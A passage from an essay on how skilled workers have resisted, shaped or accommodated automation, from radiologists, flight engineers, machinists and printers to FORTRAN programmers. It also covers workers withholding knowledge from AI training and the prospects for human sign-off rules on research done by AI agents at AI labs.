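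The two explanations are hard to separate. The opposition probably helped to narrow the approval, which shrank the market. The on-call rule also required a clinic to keep available the professional it hoped to do without, and it was unclear whether "on call" meant in the room or in the building. Payment rules would have hurt sales even if every anaesthetist had welcomed the machine. But those rules also gave professionals a kind of jurisdiction over the work, because they could earn the separate fee and a clinic using the machine could not.

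### Radiologists keep the signature

Radiologists have allowed far more machines into their work than anaesthetists did. The US market had 25 AI radiology devices in 2016, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). By the end of March 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,164, about 76% of all AI medical devices, as RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors* reports.

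These figures count products, many of which may have few users. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that about two-thirds of the manufacturers of AI medical devices have only one on the market. Use is nonetheless substantial. More than 2,100 American hospitals have installed software from one company, Qure.ai. Its founder advertises earlier diagnosis more than a lighter workload for radiologists.

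Radiology has not shrunk, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton declared in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the average US radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 and that demand for radiologists was growing fast.

One reason may be the signature. In the United States a licensed physician must approve what the AI finds, and the radiologist carries the liability, according to Medical Brief. A hospital that replaced its radiologists with software would have nobody entitled to approve the findings. (How well radiologists weigh the software's advice before they sign is another matter.)

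Their organisations have defended this arrangement in all three of Abbott's arenas:

- **Law.** In 2020 two leading radiology societies asked the FDA to slow down on AI that works without a radiologist, as Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* (2020) reports. Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, adds that they included software that only picks out normal scans, and argued that nobody had good criteria for showing that it would work at every hospital. More recently the American College of Radiology urged the FDA to protect safety as it considered a manufacturer's petition to exempt some AI tools from review before sale.
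- **Workplace.** In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its own guidance on how imaging facilities should use AI. It also runs a registry that tracks how well the tools perform.
- **Public opinion.** A handout for patients, *PFCC AI Patient Handout*, has a section headed "Why not AI alone?", which explains that radiologists also draw on medical history, symptoms and judgment.

High pay doesn't prove that the signature saved these jobs. Growing demand for scans would raise pay under any rule, and hospitals would need doctors to catch the complex cases that software misses even if the law didn't require it. Europe may provide a better test, since regulators there have cleared a tool from the company Oxipit that reads chest X-rays autonomously. If European hospitals end up needing fewer radiologists for chest X-rays while American hospitals don't, the signature will look more important.

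### The third seat in the cockpit

Flight engineers lost a legal rule that had protected their jobs. In 1948 US regulators required a flight engineer on any transport aircraft with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds, and nobody had to show that a third person made a particular aircraft safer. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test for new designs, so a manufacturer could leave out the engineer if it showed that two people could handle the work.

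The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union, then defended the third seat through contracts and arbitration, with some success. United flew its Boeing 737s with three people in the cockpit until 1981, although regulators had certified the aircraft for two, and Eastern at first agreed to three on the new 757, as Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts. In August 1980 the FAA certified the new DC-9-80 for two pilots. ALPA threatened a walkout, and the agreement that averted it led to a presidential task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

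The pilots' union, ALPA, argued that a third person gave an extra margin when work piled up, but it generally did not claim that two-person crews were unsafe. It said that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed and could add to the workload, that crowded skies called for a third pair of eyes, and that a pilot might fall ill. It also criticised the FAA's tests because they had left out mental workload and used test pilots instead of ordinary airline pilots.

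The three members of the task force came from a satellite company, NASA and the Air Force, and they recruited experts with no stake in the result. In July 1981 the members unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, 1981). They thought the same would hold for the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification.

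Their accident figures cover US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980:

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Manufacturers could cite the first row to support their case, and unions could cite the last. Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on Boeing 747s account for most of it. McLucas and colleagues preferred rates per departure, because most accidents happen near airports, and found no safety advantage for either crew size in the data.

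Some evidence did favour the union. In voluntary incident reports, two-person crews probably reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. In near-collisions that three-person crews reported and had time to avoid, the third member saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, compared with the roughly 33% expected if all three were equally watchful. But this doesn't show how often the two pilots would have seen the aircraft in time anyway.

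The later record gives no sign of the danger that the union feared. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts hull losses, meaning aircraft damaged beyond repair, up to the end of 2025:

| Aircraft | Crew | Hull losses with deaths, per million departures | All hull losses, per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 727 | Three | 0.72 | 1.25 |
| DC-10 (with its MD-10 conversions) | Three, or two once converted | 1.28 | 2.98 |
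| MD-80/-90 (the DC-9-80 and successors) | Two | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Boeing 767 | Two | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Boeing 757 | Two | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Airbus A310 | Two | 1.89 | 2.52 |

We can't credit the smaller crews with this improvement, because the two-person aircraft were also newer, and one of them, the A310, did worse than the old 727. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* reports that in 2025 the newest generation of airliners had about a third of the fatal accident rate of the generation before, although two pilots fly both. Evidently technology can change the rate a great deal without any change in crew size. A third person might still have prevented a few accidents, but any benefit lost was too small to stop the record from improving.

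### When the people who warn have jobs to lose

ALPA's members stood to lose work, and many people assumed that safety was a pretext. McLucas and colleagues disagreed, writing that it was as mistaken to think the union cared only about jobs as to think the airlines and manufacturers cared only about profit. They also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to, a bias that had little to do with money.

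Some discounting is nevertheless reasonable. Let d be the chance that a change is dangerous before anyone objects, and suppose staff always object to a dangerous change. If they also object to a fraction w of safe changes, because their jobs are at stake, then after an objection the chance of danger is

d / (d + w(1 − d))

If the chance that a change is dangerous (d) is 10% before anyone objects, an objection from staff who would object to one in ten safe changes raises it to 53%, and an objection from staff who would object to nine in ten raises it to only 11%. The chance doesn't fall below 10% in either case, so a warning from people with a stake in the outcome is never evidence that the change is safe. A true warning from them looks the same as a false one, and listeners who judge warnings only by motive will eventually ignore a true one.

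A group's claims can be checked even when it has an interest in the outcome. ALPA made claims about accident rates, near-collisions and test methods, all of which outsiders could examine. The 1981 task force rejected the third crew member, but it made two recommendations that ALPA had pressed for: that ordinary airline pilots help with certification, and that regulators give priority to keeping aircraft apart. ALPA now opposes single-pilot airliners, as it explains in *Aviation's Safeguard*. Its interest is the same as before, but the 1981 finding doesn't answer this objection, because evidence that two pilots can do the work of three doesn't show that one can do the work of two.

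Warnings from AI lab staff need the same treatment, though their interests are more mixed. A recent hire who says that agents should not run experiments unsupervised is also defending her job. An early employee with a large shareholding may lose money by giving the same warning, so there is less reason to discount it. Reassurances need the same treatment, because a lab that says its agents can safely work unsupervised has as much at stake as the airlines had.

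Outsiders are less able to settle the matter now than in 1981, when the task force could use federal accident records and borrow specialists from NASA and the Air Force. Evidence about how AI agents behave inside a lab belongs to the lab, which can withhold it even from readers of an outside assessment. Anthropic withheld such evidence from readers of METR's assessment. Whistleblower laws may protect a person who gives a warning, but outsiders would still lack the data to check it.

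### AI research has no reserved tasks

No law reserves AI research for licensed people, so the employer, which owns the agents, the computers and the code, decides what an agent may do without human approval. Lab staff have only workplace jurisdiction, which here is a custom that people approve the important steps.

For now this custom looks like Abbott's subordination, because a person approves the agents' work, much as an oncologist approves the AI's outlines. An English cancer centre can't decide by itself that its oncologists are no longer responsible for their patients, but a lab can stop requiring an engineer to approve a repair whenever it trusts the agent enough, or whenever its rivals have dropped the same requirement.

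The best-known laws on frontier AI in force in 2026 do not require a person to approve any step in AI development. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally, but lets them decide who approves what. The EU's AI Act provides for human approval in the use of some products. For example, two competent people must generally confirm a match from remote face recognition before anyone acts on it. But the Act largely exempts research done before a product reaches the market, and it places its duties for the most capable models on the company, not on a named researcher.

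China comes closer, because its ethics-review measures, in force since December 2023, require a committee to approve some sensitive research projects, including some in AI, before they start. But the committee approves a project as a whole, and agents could then carry out every step. Government contracts may impose stricter terms on particular labs.

### Would a sign-off rule work as a licence does?

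*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a licence differs from an ordinary approval step because many professional statutes place a duty on a registered person and let a company provide the service only through that person. An AI system is neither a registered person nor a company. The paper proposes that the law register such systems, make a registered individual responsible for each one, and extend the profession's insurance and disciplinary rules to the systems' work.

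AI research has no register or disciplinary body, so a law that required only human approval would let the lab choose who approves. When a radiologist refuses to sign a report, the hospital has to find another radiologist, who has the same duties and the same licence to lose. A lab manager can give the job of approving a training run to someone more willing if the first researcher refuses. The law would need to restrict the lab's choice, for example by making approvers personally liable and letting an outside body decide who qualifies and who can remove them.

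The amount of work is also an obstacle. Anthropic's agents work six hours for every hour an employee works, so checking each agent hour for even ten minutes would take up every employee's whole day. People who had to approve each step would either hold up the research or approve things they hadn't read. A more sensible rule could cover a few large decisions, such as starting a major training run or giving a new model control of the lab's computers.

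Even a real licence might not slow automation much. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that where the law expects people to take every reasonably practicable precaution, they must use a tool that outperforms them at a reasonable cost. If agents found more faults in a training run than people did, a signer who ignored the agents could be negligent. She would then have to use them and still be responsible for their results.

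A rule limited to a few large decisions would also protect very few jobs. Each lab might need a dozen signers, while agents took over the rest of the research. ALPA, by contrast, wanted a third person in every cockpit, which meant 50% more jobs than a crew of two. Researchers who asked for a dozen signers on safety grounds would be much harder to accuse of protecting their own work.

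## Whether experts share what they know

Licences and union contracts matter once a machine can do the job, but employers have often needed workers' help to reach that point, because much of what workers know is tacit. *The Paradox of Professional Input* (Ganuthula and Balaraman, 2025) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". It argues that professionals who pass this knowledge on to AI tools make the tools more useful and may also speed up the automation of their own expertise. An employer who wants the knowledge has to ask for it, record it or find a way to do without it.

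### Copying the machinist or going around him

After the Second World War, American engineers developed two ways to automate machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing the tape made the machine repeat them. The recording captured the machinist's choices of speed and depth of cut without anyone having to put them into words. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on tape as numbers. In theory, the machinist then only had to load the part and watch.

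General Electric built record-playback equipment in the 1940s, but American industry mostly adopted numerical control. The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that record-playback was a workable alternative, and that managers rejected it largely because it left machinists in charge. The machinist who made the recording decided how fast the job went, and managers already suspected machinists of holding down output. Numerical control moved such decisions to the office. Noble also attributed the outcome partly to the US Air Force, which paid for much of the development, and to engineers who preferred a mathematically complete system to one that relied on a machinist's skill.

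There are good technical objections to this account. A recorded job could be no more accurate than the hand cutting it copied, and the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curved surfaces that hardly anyone could cut accurately by hand. A programmer could also correct a single number, whereas changing a recorded job might mean making the part again. These points explain the choice of programming over recording better for aircraft than for ordinary workshops, which made simpler parts and were slow to buy the expensive new machines.

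Economists might also object that if record-playback was cheaper, some firm should have adopted it and undercut its rivals. Perhaps none did because Air Force money went into only one of the two technologies, so they never competed on equal terms. Control and profit also need not be separate motives. If machinists held output down, a manager could expect to save money by setting the pace himself, and might pay more for a machine that let him do so.

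Managers used numerical control to automate cutting without asking machinists what they knew, but they still relied on that knowledge to keep the machines running. Operators had to step in when a tool wore down, a casting was uneven or the program contained a mistake. Later machines had their own computers, and many plants let operators write and edit programs on them.

### Interviewing the specialist

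The builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s, by contrast, had to get their knowledge from the experts themselves. These programs applied a specialist's rules to a problem. MYCIN, a Stanford system that recommended treatment for serious infections, had several hundred rules. One was that a round bacterium that grows in chains and takes up a certain stain is probably a streptococcus. Engineers interviewed doctors, turned their answers into code, tested the code on cases and went back to the doctors with its mistakes. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the field, called this work the bottleneck in building expert systems.

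Ganuthula and Balaraman attribute the trouble mainly to specialists' difficulty expressing the intuitive parts of their practice. Even experts who wanted to help would have had this problem. The resulting systems covered narrow subjects and needed a lot of maintenance.

The best-known experts wanted to help, but they had little to lose. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the chemist Carl Djerassi worked on DENDRAL, a program for identifying chemical structures, as research partners who shared the credit. General Electric turned to David Smith, its leading locomotive troubleshooter, and Campbell Soup to Aldo Cimino, who understood its giant sterilising cookers. The companies chose both men because they were near retirement and would soon take their knowledge with them, so a program that could do their work threatened little of their future pay. These stories also come largely from people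 who built or promoted expert systems and had little reason to write about specialists who refused, so we can learn almost nothing from them about what a 35-year-old troubleshooter would have done.

Machine learning has made the interview less important. Ganuthula and Balaraman describe how professionals now pass on what they know by showing a system examples, correcting its output, and explaining decisions they used to make without comment. A doctor who labels scans or a lawyer who fixes a draft contract may do this without meaning to teach anything. This resembles record-playback more than the expert-system interview, because it captures what people do whether or not they can explain it. *The Paradox of Professional Input* argues from other people's research, though, and doesn't test how professionals behave once they realise their work is teaching the system.

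### What workers do when they find out

Cullen, Li and Li (2025) ran that test in *Labor as Capital*. In early 2025 they recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Half watched a two-minute video about what AI can do in the workplace. The others watched a similar video that also explained that AI learns these skills from records of people at work, such as customer calls and screen recordings.

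More than 80% of participants said they had knowledge, in areas such as dealing with clients or managing projects, that their employers had not written down. Participants who learned where the training data came from scored 35% higher than those who did not on an index of reluctance to document their work, give a recorded demonstration or accept more monitoring. They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored channels, but that difference was not statistically significant.

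People may not do what they say in a survey, so Cullen and colleagues also made a real request. The participants earned money from surveys, and companies are building AI that imitates survey takers, so the economists asked to use the participants' answers for AI development. Nearly everyone agreed, and the video lowered agreement by only 3%.

A later experiment found much more resistance. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes the March 2026 version of the paper, in which 971 Prolific participants could earn a $10 bonus by sharing their past survey data. This time the video explained that AI could learn from records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers. Of those who saw it, 41% turned down the bonus, compared with 25% of those who saw a video that didn't mention training. Those who saw the video about training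 were also less willing to take future surveys at their usual pay.

With roughly 485 people in each group, a gap of 16 percentage points is too large to put down to chance. But most of the people who refused after watching the video would probably have refused anyway, perhaps to protect their privacy. The video may have had more effect than the 2025 one because it made the threat personal, by telling people that AI could learn from the form they had just filled in rather than from workers in general.

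### One worker's sale lowers another's wage

*Labor as Capital* also uses a mathematical model to show why workers might hold back knowledge. A firm employs several people over two periods. In the first, each worker decides how much knowledge to reveal, and the firm can use the records to train an AI system. In the second, the firm and workers bargain over wages again. If the AI can produce some of the output of a worker who leaves, the firm has less to lose from a departure and can pay less. Workers who don't foresee this share everything and earn less later, while those who do hold back, which lowers output immediately and makes the AI worse. The loss can be large enough to hurt the firm too, in which case it would do better to promise not to train on its workers' data, if they believed the promise.

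Most participants who answered the policy questions liked the idea of owning their work data, and about 70% supported a right to sell it individually. According to the model, that right could leave them worse off, as an example with two workers shows.

Suppose Anna and Ben will each produce $100,000 of output next year, and each splits it equally with the firm. Without AI, an empty position produces nothing, so each earns $50,000. An AI trained on one person's data would produce $40,000 in an empty position. Their knowledge overlaps, so adding the second person's data raises this only to $50,000. Each worker now splits with the firm only the difference between $100,000 and what the AI could produce, so the wage is $30,000 if the firm has data from one of them and $25,000 if it has data from both.

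If only Anna sells, her wage falls by $20,000, so she wants at least that much for her data. The firm saves $20,000 on her wage and another $20,000 on Ben's, so it would pay up to $40,000. They settle halfway, at $30,000. If both sell, each sale adds only $5,000 to the fall in each wage. Each seller therefore wants at least $5,000, the firm would pay up to $10,000 per sale, and the price is $7,500.

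| Who sells their data | Anna's income | Ben's income | The firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Anna only | $60,000 | $30,000 | $110,000 |
| Ben only | $30,000 | $60,000 | $110,000 |
| Both | $32,500 | $32,500 | $135,000 |

Anna is better off selling her data whether or not Ben sells his, and the same is true for Ben. So both sell, and each ends up $17,500 poorer than if neither had. They lose out because each sale lowers the other's wage, which the seller doesn't have to consider. Owning the data is still better for them than the usual arrangement today, in which the firm takes it without paying and each would earn $25,000.

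Collective ownership removes the problem because Anna and Ben make one bargain over their wages and all of the data. If talks break down, the firm has neither workers nor AI, so it can't use Anna's data to push down Ben's pay. Each worker keeps at least $50,000. Suppose the AI also adds $40,000 of new output by working alongside them. If the firm gets half of that and the workers split the other half, each worker ends up with $60,000 and the firm with $120,000. Neither worker has a reason to hide what they know.

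Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out conflicts within a union, which could be serious because a star performer's records may be worth far more than a beginner's. But this kind of collective deal has a precedent in the contract terms the Screen Actors Guild won in 2023, which stop studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. Other proposals are less clear about who would own the rights. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine policy directions. If this protection gave each worker a separate right to sell, it could lead to the outcome in the bottom row of the table.

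### How far a survey panel predicts professionals

The participants in the 2025 experiment were a plausible match for professionals. Salaried participants earned about $86,500 on average, 72% of the sample managed someone, and 18% worked in computing or mathematics. The experiment's weakness is that their decision had lower stakes than an employee's. Participants who turned down a stranger's offer on a website gave up only $10, whereas an employee who refuses to document a process can lose a promotion or a job, and a manager will probably ask why.

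Professionals also have more to protect, since an AI that can plan investments threatens an adviser's whole career, not just a side income, as one that fills in surveys does. So the experiment could overstate or understate professionals' reluctance to share, and the 41% isn't a forecast of how many engineers would refuse. The experiment's most useful finding is that people's willingness to share depends on what they think will happen to the data, and that is likely to be true of professionals too.

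### Professionals who sell

Thousands of professionals have agreed to train AI for much more than $10. Mercor, a start-up that hires experts to produce training data and sells it to AI companies, may be the largest buyer of their time. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company advertised an average rate of $86 an hour and paid out about $2m a day. By July it was paying more than $4m a day to over 30,000 contractors, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026). That is about $133 a day each, or an hour and a half of work at the average rate advertised in January, so for most of them this is probably a sideline.

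AI companies need these people because most work is harder to check than code. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report, explains that a model can learn to write software by trial and error because a program either runs or it doesn't. There is no equally objective test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the companies pay experts to write a long list of standards that a good answer must meet. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing that offered financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour for work that included auditing how a model builds a portfolio and plans a client's retirement.

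Professionals may still fear replacement despite these rates. 凤凰网 describes a woman it calls Katya, who had gone into content marketing for a steadier career and then lost her work to ChatGPT. Mercor invited her to write sample chatbot questions, ideal answers and the standards for judging them. The invitation depressed her, but she took the job because she was unemployed and needed somewhere to live. The project stopped two days after she started.

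In the example of Anna and Ben, someone like Katya threatens them most as a seller. If she knows what they know and has already lost her job, she has no wage to protect, so she would accept any price above zero for data that saves the firm $40,000 on the other two. Anna and Ben could therefore still lose even if they owned their data jointly. A collective agreement has to cover everyone with similar knowledge, including people who are unemployed or work elsewhere, and very few unions cover all of them.

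Experts who sell their knowledge may not be able to do so for long. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor, found that her corrections became unnecessary within about a week. She has since left for a job in sales. *Human Resources Director* reports that other contractors said their training work had eliminated their own roles within months.

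### Recording staff at Meta

An employer can avoid paying for knowledge by recording its own staff. Meta, which develops its own AI models, tried this in 2026 with software called the Model Capability Initiative. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reported that the software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on US employees' computers. Meta told them in a memo that they could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work", according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). Meta was also planning to lay off 10% of its workforce.

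In a Yale Law Journal essay, the legal scholar Ajunwa uses the term "captured capital" for worker data that employers collect coercively and use to automate the work. American law mostly allows this. Cullen and colleagues note that US employees generally have no explicit right to the data their work generates, and that the firm owns whatever they produce within the scope of the job.

Meta's staff resisted anyway. At first they could not opt out, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, which the petitioners said wasn't enough. Meta suspended the programme only after one of its engineers found that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. The company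 said taking part would be optional if the programme came back.

This is probably the closest public case to AI lab staff refusing to hand over what they know, since Meta had launched the programme inside its AI unit. Some employees feared that the data would help to replace them, but they also worried about passwords, immigration papers and credit card details. The leak gave Meta a reason unrelated to jobs to stop the programme, so we can't tell what the petition would have achieved without the leak.

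Meta said in its announcement that models were already good at research and coding but bad at ordinary tasks like choosing from a dropdown menu, so it wasn't mainly after expertise either. A record of keystrokes would teach models those ordinary tasks well, but it would be much less useful for teaching them why a researcher thinks one experiment is worth running and another is not.

### What the labs already have on file

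Frontier labs hardly need keystroke software to learn how their researchers work, because company systems already store the code, the settings and results of each experiment, and most of the written discussion. Anthropic's records, for example, were detailed enough for it to measure Claude's share of the work.

Whenever a researcher corrects an agent's work, the log could also record what the agent had tried, what the researcher told it to do instead and whether that worked. This record is close to an ideal training example, and the researcher produces it in the course of ordinary work. About 60% of the participants in Cullen and colleagues' 2025 experiment said they had useful work information in AI accounts that their employers didn't control. A lab researcher who works through the company's own agents has much less chance to keep such information private.

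To withhold what they know, lab staff would have to stop using the agents or use them badly. In the model, each worker can withhold knowledge but loses something by doing so, and lab staff would probably lose a lot. A researcher who lets an agent repeat a known mistake falls behind colleagues who correct theirs. One who keeps a good idea to herself gets no credit for it, and somebody else may publish it or build it first.

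The knowledge most likely to go unrecorded is the reasoning behind decisions that leave little trace. For example, a researcher might see a surprisingly good result, suspect that some test questions leaked into the training data, mention this to a colleague over lunch and drop the project. The log would show only a promising experiment that nobody followed up. An agent that learned from it might conclude that the idea was bad, rather than learn to doubt the measurement as the researcher did. Ideas that people reject before typing anything leave even less of a record. A lab's staff may have made thousands of such judgments that they never wrote down, without deciding to hide any of them.

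A lab might also get around experts' reluctance to share what they know, as manufacturers got around machinists with numerical control. Agents that can run enough experiments and see which ones work may develop their own judgment without copying anyone's. This is easiest for small experiments that give a clear answer in an hour. A large training run can take months and be very expensive, so a lab can't let an agent learn from hundreds of failed ones. Experienced people's knowledge of what goes wrong in large runs is likely to stay valuable for longer, and they would have the most to gain by keeping it to themselves.

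Even there, one person's silence does little if others know the same thing. If ten people understand why a certain kind of large run fails, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, compared with 90% if only one person knows. A researcher who would gain by slowing automation is therefore more likely to succeed by withholding something only she knows, but a lab has good reason to make sure that more than one person understands each major training run.

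Outsiders would struggle to detect whether experts at a lab are withholding what they know. The fall in attendance at OpenAI's office hours could be due to less forthcoming experts, but help from agents is a much likelier cause. Agents' success rates are also ambiguous, because an agent that lacks a piece of advice fails in the same way whether the expert hid it or never thought to mention it. Better evidence would come from how researchers respond when a lab asks them to write down the standards for a good research decision, as Mercor's contractors do. Researchers who readily fix an agent's code but keep finding reasons to put off that request would be behaving much as *Labor as Capital* predicts.

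## Moving to the tasks that remain

A researcher who puts off writing down her standards may still happily let an agent fix her code. Experts often welcome a machine that takes over the dull part of their job, provided it leaves them some work they value and demand for the product grows enough to keep them busy. They then lose little and may gain, so they have little reason to resist.

The condition about demand is hard to meet. If a machine lets one person do the work of four, customers must buy four times as much for everyone to keep their job at the same hours.

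### Printers, stonecutters and bottle blowers

In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, Barnett (1926) compared three American crafts that faced new machines between the late 1880s and the 1920s, and found that printers fared best. A printer working by hand set about 1,000 ems an hour (an em is a printers' measure of text), while a Linotype operator working at a keyboard set 4,000 to 6,000. About 7,500 Linotypes were running in the United States and Canada by January 1904, enough to do the work of 36,000 hand printers.

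Far fewer printers lost their jobs. At 15 New York offices that had installed 293 machines by 1895, the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968, a drop of fewer than two per machine, partly because the offices had printers they already employed run the machines. From about 1897, growing demand more than made up for further losses. Publishers used the cheaper typesetting to print bigger newspapers, and book printers, competing with one another, passed the savings on to customers, who ordered more.

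The International Typographical Union voted to recognise typesetting machines in 1888, when fewer than 100 were in use, and from 1889 it required that trained printers run them. Local branches accepted lower pay for members while they learned, and some bought or rented machines for practice. In 1894 the union's president warned members that undercutting the Linotype would mean pay cuts of 40% to 60%. By 1904 machine operators in the largest cities earned about 20% more per hour than hand printers had in 1891, and most worked eight hours a day instead of ten.

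Barnett thought the nature of the machine explained all this better than the strength of the union, which some labour leaders credited at the time. Non-union offices could hire anyone, but they also chose printers, and experiments with unskilled operators failed. A Linotype's output depended on the operator's skill, and he used nearly everything a hand printer knew except where each letter lay in the case. Older men who couldn't work fast enough did lose their jobs.

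Stonecutters had less to offer an employer who bought a planer, a machine that smoothed building stone and cut mouldings. Employers had already trained labourers to run it, and it was unclear whether a stonecutter did the job any better. Each planer did the work of seven or eight men. Even if the union had won every operator's job, there would have been at most one such job for every ten stonecutters.

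Demand didn't help the stonecutters either. The installed price of Indiana's Bedford limestone in Chicago fell from $1.85 a cubic foot in the late 1880s to about $1.12 in 1913, but builders were turning to concrete and terracotta. By 1915, planers and other new tools had probably pushed half the stonecutters out of the trade.

Stonecutters' unions had fought the planer. An independent union in Chicago stopped every planer in the city in 1899, and in 1900 the national union banned shipments of machine-cut stone to cities that had got rid of the machines. Branches near the quarries often ignored the ban because their members made their living from such shipments. Employers also set up rival unions, and the national union gave up its rules in 1908.

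The bottle blowers faced two very different machines. The first, which spread from 1898, made only jars and wide-mouthed bottles and needed two skilled operators. Demand for bottles was growing quickly for reasons unrelated to the machine, so most blowers who lost work to it could move to other branches of the trade. Many fruit-jar blowers, however, were too specialised to switch easily to beer bottles. The number of hand blowers rose from about 6,000 in 1897 to 9,000 in 1905. The union also tried to compete with the machine on price by cutting the rate for blowing ordinary fruit jars by hand by 45% in 1898, but a leading manufacturer installed machines the next year.

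The Owens machine came next. It sucked molten glass from the furnace and formed the bottle automatically. Its inventor, Michael Owens, was a bottle blower by trade. Someone had to watch the machine, but their skill had no effect on its speed. It cut the labour cost of a gross (144) of pint beer bottles from $1.47 to 10 cents. Bottle output roughly doubled between 1905 and 1917, far too little to keep the blowers at work. Cheaper bottles did little to raise demand, because the bottle is a small part of what a customer pays for beer.

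| Machine | Hand workers whose work one machine did | Who could run it | What happened to the craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | About 5 | Printers, better than anyone else | Most printers kept or regained work |
| Stone planer | 7 or 8 | Trained labourers | About half the stonecutters left by 1915 |
| First bottle machines | 6, over two shifts | Skilled operators | Hand blowers increased from 6,000 to 9,000 |
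| Owens machine | 54 by 1917 | Attendants | Hand blowers fell from 9,000 to 2,000 by 1917 and 1,000 by 1924 |

Printers kept the Linotype jobs because they were still the best people to run the machine and because cheaper typesetting created more work. The glassblowers' union had also won control of machine jobs by 1905, but the Owens machine left almost no work that an employer would pay a blower's wage for. The printers' advantage lasted until computers could set type, which is why New York's printers were bargaining over lifetime jobs in 1974.

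### Programmers automate their own coding

In the early 1950s a programmer had to write a calculation in the computer's own instructions, fit the program into a tiny memory and find tricks to make it run fast. Programmers themselves built FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957. It let people write something close to ordinary mathematical formulas, which a program called a compiler then turned into machine instructions.

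Many of their colleagues disliked the idea. John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project, recalled in *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976) that they saw themselves as a "priesthood" whose skills were too complex for ordinary people. By his account, they gladly accepted simple aids for clerical drudgery but objected to any plan that would let outsiders program. They also thought it foolish to expect a machine to match the inventiveness that an efficient program required.

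They had some evidence for this. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler at MIT had a compiler for formulas running by January 1954, but programs written with it ran about ten times slower. Computer time was expensive, so few people could afford the slowdown. Backus wrote in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that programmers were right to regard their work as a complex and creative art.

IBM had a financial reason to try again. Writing and correcting programs already cost more than running them, and the gap would widen as computers got cheaper. Nine people did most of the work on the Fortran compiler over about three years. According to the forum post *Anecdotal Fortran*, Backus feared that users would reject it if its programs ran half as fast as hand-written ones. Its programs often ran as fast or faster, and the compiler rearranged calculations in ways that surprised the people who wrote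 it.

Programmers then adopted FORTRAN quickly. In April 1958, a year after its release, a survey of 26 sites with the IBM 704, the computer it was written for, found that more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. The number of programmers in the United States grew from some thousands in the mid-1950s to well over 100,000 by 1970, although counts from that period are rough. Part of this growth came from computers becoming much cheaper and more common. FORTRAN also contributed, because programmers had been a large part of the cost of using a computer, and making each of them more productive made many more programs worth writing.

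The priests were right that FORTRAN would let scientists and engineers write programs without mastering the machine, and the skill that had set the priesthood apart lost much of its value. Plenty of skilled work remained, such as turning a vague problem into exact steps and finding out why the answer was wrong. But programmers lost some independence. By 1976, Backus wrote, managers often told a programmer how to write a program and how long it should take.

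Backus called his account biased, and it comes from the winning side. He long believed that his group got the idea of using formulas from a demonstration of the MIT compiler, until he saw a letter showing that they had planned to use them before the demonstration. His description of the priesthood's motives deserves similar caution. A programmer who rejected a compiler because it was slow would have behaved in much the same way as one who feared for his status.

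### Removing the simple tasks or the expert ones

The priesthood's distinction between drudgery and skilled work is central to a recent economic model. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks it removes. If it removes the simple ones, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the expert ones, more people can do the remaining work, and pay falls.

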